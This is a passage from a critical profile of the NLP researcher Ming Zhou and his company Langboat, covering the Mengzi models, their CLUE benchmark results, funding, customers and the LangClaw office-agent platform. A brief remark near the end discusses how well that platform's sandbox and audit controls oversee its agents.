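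Some papers credited to Zhou may be by other researchers with the same name. dblp distinguishes eight others called Ming Zhou, among them a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two people at Tsinghua, where Zhou once taught. Entry "0001" is his, since it gives the Harbin doctorate of 1991, Microsoft and Langboat, but it includes several papers that look like somebody else's, such as one on a blockchain system for managing digital NBA trading cards. The 27 papers from 2020 are more likely to be his, because they deal with language and have his known colleagues as co-authors. Rei's scripts collect names automatically from conference websites and might have added a namesake's papers to Zhou's score, though it would take many of them to explain a place so near the top.

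### The Harbin prize

Zhou has kept up his connection with Harbin Institute of Technology since leaving Microsoft. He and Haifeng Wang are among more than ten computing alumni who pay for a prize for students doing AI research at the university's three campuses. The university, which reported the first award ceremony in November 2025, says Wang started the prize. Six doctoral and twelve master's students received it at the ceremony, held on 28 June. Li Sheng, whose group Zhou joined as a student in the 1980s, spoke at the ceremony and received a plaque from the university for the fortieth anniversary of the machine translation laboratory.

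## Why did he found Langboat, and what has it become?

Zhou announced on social media on 17 December 2020 that he was leaving Microsoft. He believed he had achieved his two aims from 1999, and he was about to become chief scientist of the AI institute at Sinovation Ventures, Kai-Fu Lee's venture capital firm. Lee had founded Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in 1998 and was still running it when Zhou arrived the next year. According to Synced, the institute's goal was to bring AI research closer to business.

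The new job led to a company within weeks. Sinovation began incubating Langboat in January 2021, according to an article by Lin Mengxue of the news site Huanqiu, based on an interview with Zhou that December. Langboat was formally founded in June. Sinovation Ventures' early 2022 announcement, *Sinovation Incubated NLP Startup Langboat Completed Pre-A Financing*, says its AI institute led the seed round, so Zhou's first backer was the institute where he was chief scientist. Another Sinovation fund led the angel round, which closed in August. When Langboat published its first technical report in October, its staff still had Sinovation email addresses.

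### His reasons and Lee's

Zhou explained the company to Lin by distinguishing "perceptual" from "cognitive" intelligence. Perceptual systems, such as face and speech recognition, handle sight, sound and touch, and by 2021 they worked fairly well. Cognitive intelligence means understanding language and reasoning from it. Zhou thought language was a bottleneck because the same words can mean different things in a different context or tone of voice. Pre-trained models had begun to remove it, and he pointed to better question answering, search and translation.

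That can't be the whole explanation, since his group had built UniLM, a pre-trained model, inside Microsoft. His other reasons were commercial. He told Lin that companies which had gone digital now wanted software that could draw conclusions from their data. In the 2022 announcement he added that government policy favoured start-ups in advanced technology, and that he wanted to help office workers with searching, translating, analysing and writing reports.

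Lee's reason was that he had seen the rise of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from ordinary text by predicting missing pieces of it, and expected it to take language understanding beyond the human level. Both men were promoting an investment when they said this. Still, Lee made his forecast months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it has held up well.

### A bet on small models

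In 2021 Chinese laboratories were competing to build bigger models. Huawei's Pangu had 200 billion parameters, the numerical weights that a network learns in training. Langboat instead built a family of smaller models called Mengzi, after the philosopher Mencius. *Mengzi* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argued that businesses needed models of around 100 million parameters, because large ones cost too much to train and run. Of the paper's seven authors, the first four did the work as interns from four universities, and Zhou is listed last.

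The basic model has 103 million parameters and the same design as RoBERTa, an improved version of Google's BERT. The team trained it on 300 gigabytes of Chinese text from Wikipedia, news and the wider web, using 32 Nvidia 3090-series graphics cards, which Nvidia sells mainly to gamers.

Most of the training consisted of filling gaps, as BERT's did. In the sentence 周明在北京工作 ("Zhou Ming works in Beijing"), for example, the program might hide 京, the second character of "Beijing". Zhang and colleagues added further exercises to get more out of each sentence:

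- The network labels parts of speech and names, so here it should mark 工作 ("works") as a verb and 北京 as a place. A standard program supplied the correct labels automatically. At Kodensha, Zhou had done part of this job with hand-written rules.
- Given two neighbouring passages, the network decides whether they are in the right order.
- A method called "dynamic gradient correction" is supposed to reduce the damage that the gaps do to a sentence's structure. The paper doesn't explain how it works.

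To save time, the team used short passages for nine-tenths of the training and longer ones only at the end.

None of this changed the network's design. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a company which had installed a language model would not want to pay engineers to rebuild the software around it. With Mengzi, the company could replace the old weights and keep everything else the same.

On 24 October 2021, Langboat released a basic model, a 220-million-parameter model for writing text, one for describing pictures and one for finance. The finance model had extra training on 20 gigabytes of financial news, company announcements and research reports. This made little difference in the published tests, where the model beat an ordinary RoBERTa by less than one point on every measure. Most of the test sets were Langboat's own.

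### What the CLUE ranking showed

In July 2021, a month after the company's founding, a larger Mengzi with about one billion parameters took first place on CLUE, a set of Chinese language-understanding tests. The tests include classifying news headlines, choosing the right idiom for a gap and answering questions about a passage. Zhang and colleagues give scores on nine tests for the leading models, and the averages work out as follows:

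| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mengzi | about 1 billion | 85.2 |
| ShenZhou | about 10 billion | 84.8 |
| Motian | about 1 billion | 84.0 |
| BERTSG | about 10 billion | 83.6 |
| Pangu | 200 billion | 83.0 |

The result is good evidence that model size did not decide performance on these tests. Mengzi beat Pangu on seven of the nine with about one two-hundredth of the parameters. Motian, which was about as small as Mengzi, also finished ahead of Pangu.

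The ranking is much weaker evidence that Langboat had a better way of training language models. Competitors on CLUE adapt their model to each test with labelled examples, and Zhang and colleagues used several further techniques that they say were mainly for the leaderboard. For the idiom test, they also trained on sentences from their text collection that contained each idiom. On the three tests for which they published a breakdown, such techniques added between 2.6 and 3.9 points in development. Mengzi's average lead was 2.2 points over Pangu and 0.4 over ShenZhou. The other teams used their own enhancements, so we can't tell from the ranking whether Mengzi led because the model was better or because its team tuned it more skilfully.

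The winning model was also not one of the four that Langboat released. The fair comparison for the 103-million-parameter version is with a RoBERTa of about the same size. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, Mengzi beat that model on eight of nine tests and was slightly behind on the other, classifying app descriptions (60.68 to 60.80), though they say it improved on every test. Over 60% of its total gain came from one test, working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 87.5 to RoBERTa's 67.2.

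The ranking did help Langboat raise money. Eight Roads, an investment firm backed by the Fidelity group, cited the ranking and the low cost of the company's technology in *Our investment in Langboat*.

### Money and customers

Eight Roads and Lenovo Capital, the computer maker's venture arm, led the Pre-A round of nearly 100 million yuan in early 2022. Zhongguancun Science City, a company funded by the party committee and government of Beijing's Haidian district, led a further round in March 2023. China Daily's *LangBoat completes Pre-A financing round* (2023) put the total raised by then at several hundred million yuan. In spring 2026 Langboat's website still listed only Sinovation, Lenovo, Eight Roads and Zhongguancun Science City as investors, so it has probably not announced a large new backer since.

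Langboat targeted finance from the beginning. It had specialised models for finance and marketing by September 2021, and in December Zhou told Lin it was building a search engine for the financial industry. A small model suits banks and fund managers because they can run it on their own computers and keep confidential documents in-house.

Langboat names several customers and partners. China AMC, a fund manager, uses its technology to pick out bad news about companies. Hithink RoyalFlush, a financial information firm, uses it to extract facts from text and work out what users are asking for. The investment bank CICC uses its machine translation, the subject of Zhou's doctorate. Langboat says the system made CICC's translators 40% more efficient but does not say how this was measured. Outside finance, it has worked with Huawei on translation and with the publisher COL on software that helps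 people write novels.

### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT weakened the case for tuning a separate small model for each job, because a single large model could now follow instructions for thousands of tasks, often without any task-specific training. Langboat adjusted quickly, and by March 2023 it was offering models with one billion to one hundred billion parameters, as Yunfeng Zhang (2023) reported in *AIGC Company Langboat Nets more than 100 Mn in Pre-A+ Round*.

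Zhou justified competing by saying that "China's AI advantage lies in data and scenarios". By "scenarios" he seems to have meant the country's many practical settings for using AI. The same month, Langboat signed an agreement with AInnovation, a manufacturing AI company that Lee chaired. According to Sinovation Ventures, Zhou said the two companies would build models like ChatGPT for manufacturing and other industries. Langboat could not outspend the big laboratories, so he was looking for an advantage in knowledge of particular industries.

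Langboat's chatbot model appears to have been registered on 5 December 2023, judging by its registration code, Beijing-MengZiGPT-20231205. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register generative AI services of this kind before offering them to the public. Registration therefore allows the company to offer the service, but it is little evidence of the model's quality.

Langboat made a 13-billion-parameter model, Mengzi3-13B, freely available at the end of March 2024, and an 8-billion-parameter model soon afterwards. Langboat described the smaller model as "lightweight", although it has eight times as many parameters as the Mengzi model that won on CLUE. Zhou still aimed to build smaller models than his competitors, but he let their size grow.

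In its public description of Mengzi3-13B-Base, Langboat reports that the model scored 65.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the highest of the ten models compared. The model did less well at school mathematics, scoring 63.1% against 72.3% for a Chinese model half its size, and came fourth in programming among the models with a score.

According to the description, Mengzi3-13B also uses the architecture of Llama, Meta's open model, and Langboat produced it by "continuing to train" on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This fits poorly with the company's statement that its Mengzi models are "fully self-developed". Many companies use Llama's design but train their own weights from scratch. Continued training, however, implies an existing model, which Langboat does not name. That model could have been Langboat's own, and the "self-developed" claim may refer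 to later models, so the claim is unproved rather than false.

Langboat's page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed 21 models in July 2026, and the most recent update was in September 2024. Langboat may have kept improving Mengzi privately, but outsiders have had no new version to test there for almost two years.

### How big is it?

Langboat is small compared with China's leading model companies. In May 2026 the technology site DoNews reported that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had raised a total of 37.6 billion yuan. Even if the "several hundred million" yuan Langboat raised was 900 million, Moonshot has raised about forty times as much. MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January, had a market value of about 228 billion yuan. The difference in model size is even greater. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Beijing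 Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). That is over 200 times as many as Langboat's Mengzi3-13B.

In 2023 Lee himself founded a rival, 01.AI, to develop large language models. It raised money that year at a valuation of $1 billion, as Osawa and Yang reported in The Information. Sinovation had invested in Langboat's March 2023 round, but Lee put his own time into 01.AI, which was better funded. The two companies' businesses have since become more similar. In *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026), a February broadcast, the speakers presented 2026 as "Year Zero" for companies putting teams of AI agents to work, and Langboat now sells such teams too.

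Langboat often says that The Information named it in 2023 as one of five companies that could become China's OpenAI. That distinction looks dated now that Langboat has become a supplier of business software.

### Awards

Langboat won its first major prize in September 2021 at HICOOL, a Beijing competition for entrepreneurs that drew 4,018 entries. The company says it won the "top prize", but Lin reports more exactly that it won a first prize in the track for AI and financial technology.

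Langboat also reports that it became a World Economic Forum Technology Pioneer, a distinction for young companies, in 2023. Lenovo Capital announced the award too, but it is an investor in Langboat and so not a neutral source. The Forum's profile of Langboat describes its business but does not mention the award. Langboat is the only source for Zhou's personal honour, a China Entrepreneur of the Year award in a 2023 contest for "rising stars".

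That September Langboat (2023) announced that it was on a list of generative AI companies to watch. The organisers chose 125 of the 529 companies that applied, so the list was not very exclusive.

### LangClaw and his present role

By spring 2026 Langboat was promoting LangClaw, a platform for AI agents that carry out office work. The name recalls OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had 20 million monthly users within a month, according to *China's OpenClaw craze* (Fang, 2026). Langboat does not say whether its product uses OpenClaw's code.

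Langboat's *LangClaw Enterprise Digital Workforce Platform* gives the weekly business report as an example of a task LangClaw can do. An employee normally collects figures from the customer database, spreadsheets and other systems, cleans them up and writes the report. LangClaw breaks the request into steps, fetches the data, looks for trends and anomalies, draws charts and sends the result by email or through Feishu, a workplace messaging app. Several agents can share a longer job, and the system keeps a memory of earlier work. Langboat says this cuts a three-hour task to ten minutes and reduces human involvement by 80%, but it doesn't name a customer or describe a test to support either figure.

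Langboat's stated controls are data encryption, monitoring while the agents run, a sandbox that limits what the agents can reach, and an audit trail that records what they do. The sandbox and audit trail are sensible, but they help less with the other use Langboat advertises, in which agents group customers, devise a marketing plan and contact those customers "with no manual intervention". An agent has to reach outside the sandbox to message a customer, and an audit trail reveals a mistake only afterwards. Requiring a person to approve the plan first would be a stronger safeguard, but Langboat doesn't mention such a requirement.

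These product features are not a good guide to what Zhou thinks about AI risk. His remarks to Lin and in the funding and partnership announcements, all from 2021 to 2023, are about technology and markets. Those were not occasions for discussing the dangers of AI, so his silence doesn't mean he is unconcerned. His remarks also don't show what he thinks of the far more capable models of 2026.

Zhou is Langboat's founder and chief executive, while a colleague who previously worked at Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud runs its daily operations. It is less certain whether Zhou is still chief scientist at Sinovation Ventures. He held the post in March 2023, and Sinovation still listed him in it on its Chinese website in June 2026. But Sinovation evidently hasn't updated that entry for years, since it doesn't mention Langboat and lists him as a current vice-president of the China Computer Federation,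 a post Langboat says he used to hold. Langboat's biographies of him don't mention the Sinovation post, so he may have given it up, or it may have become a courtesy title.
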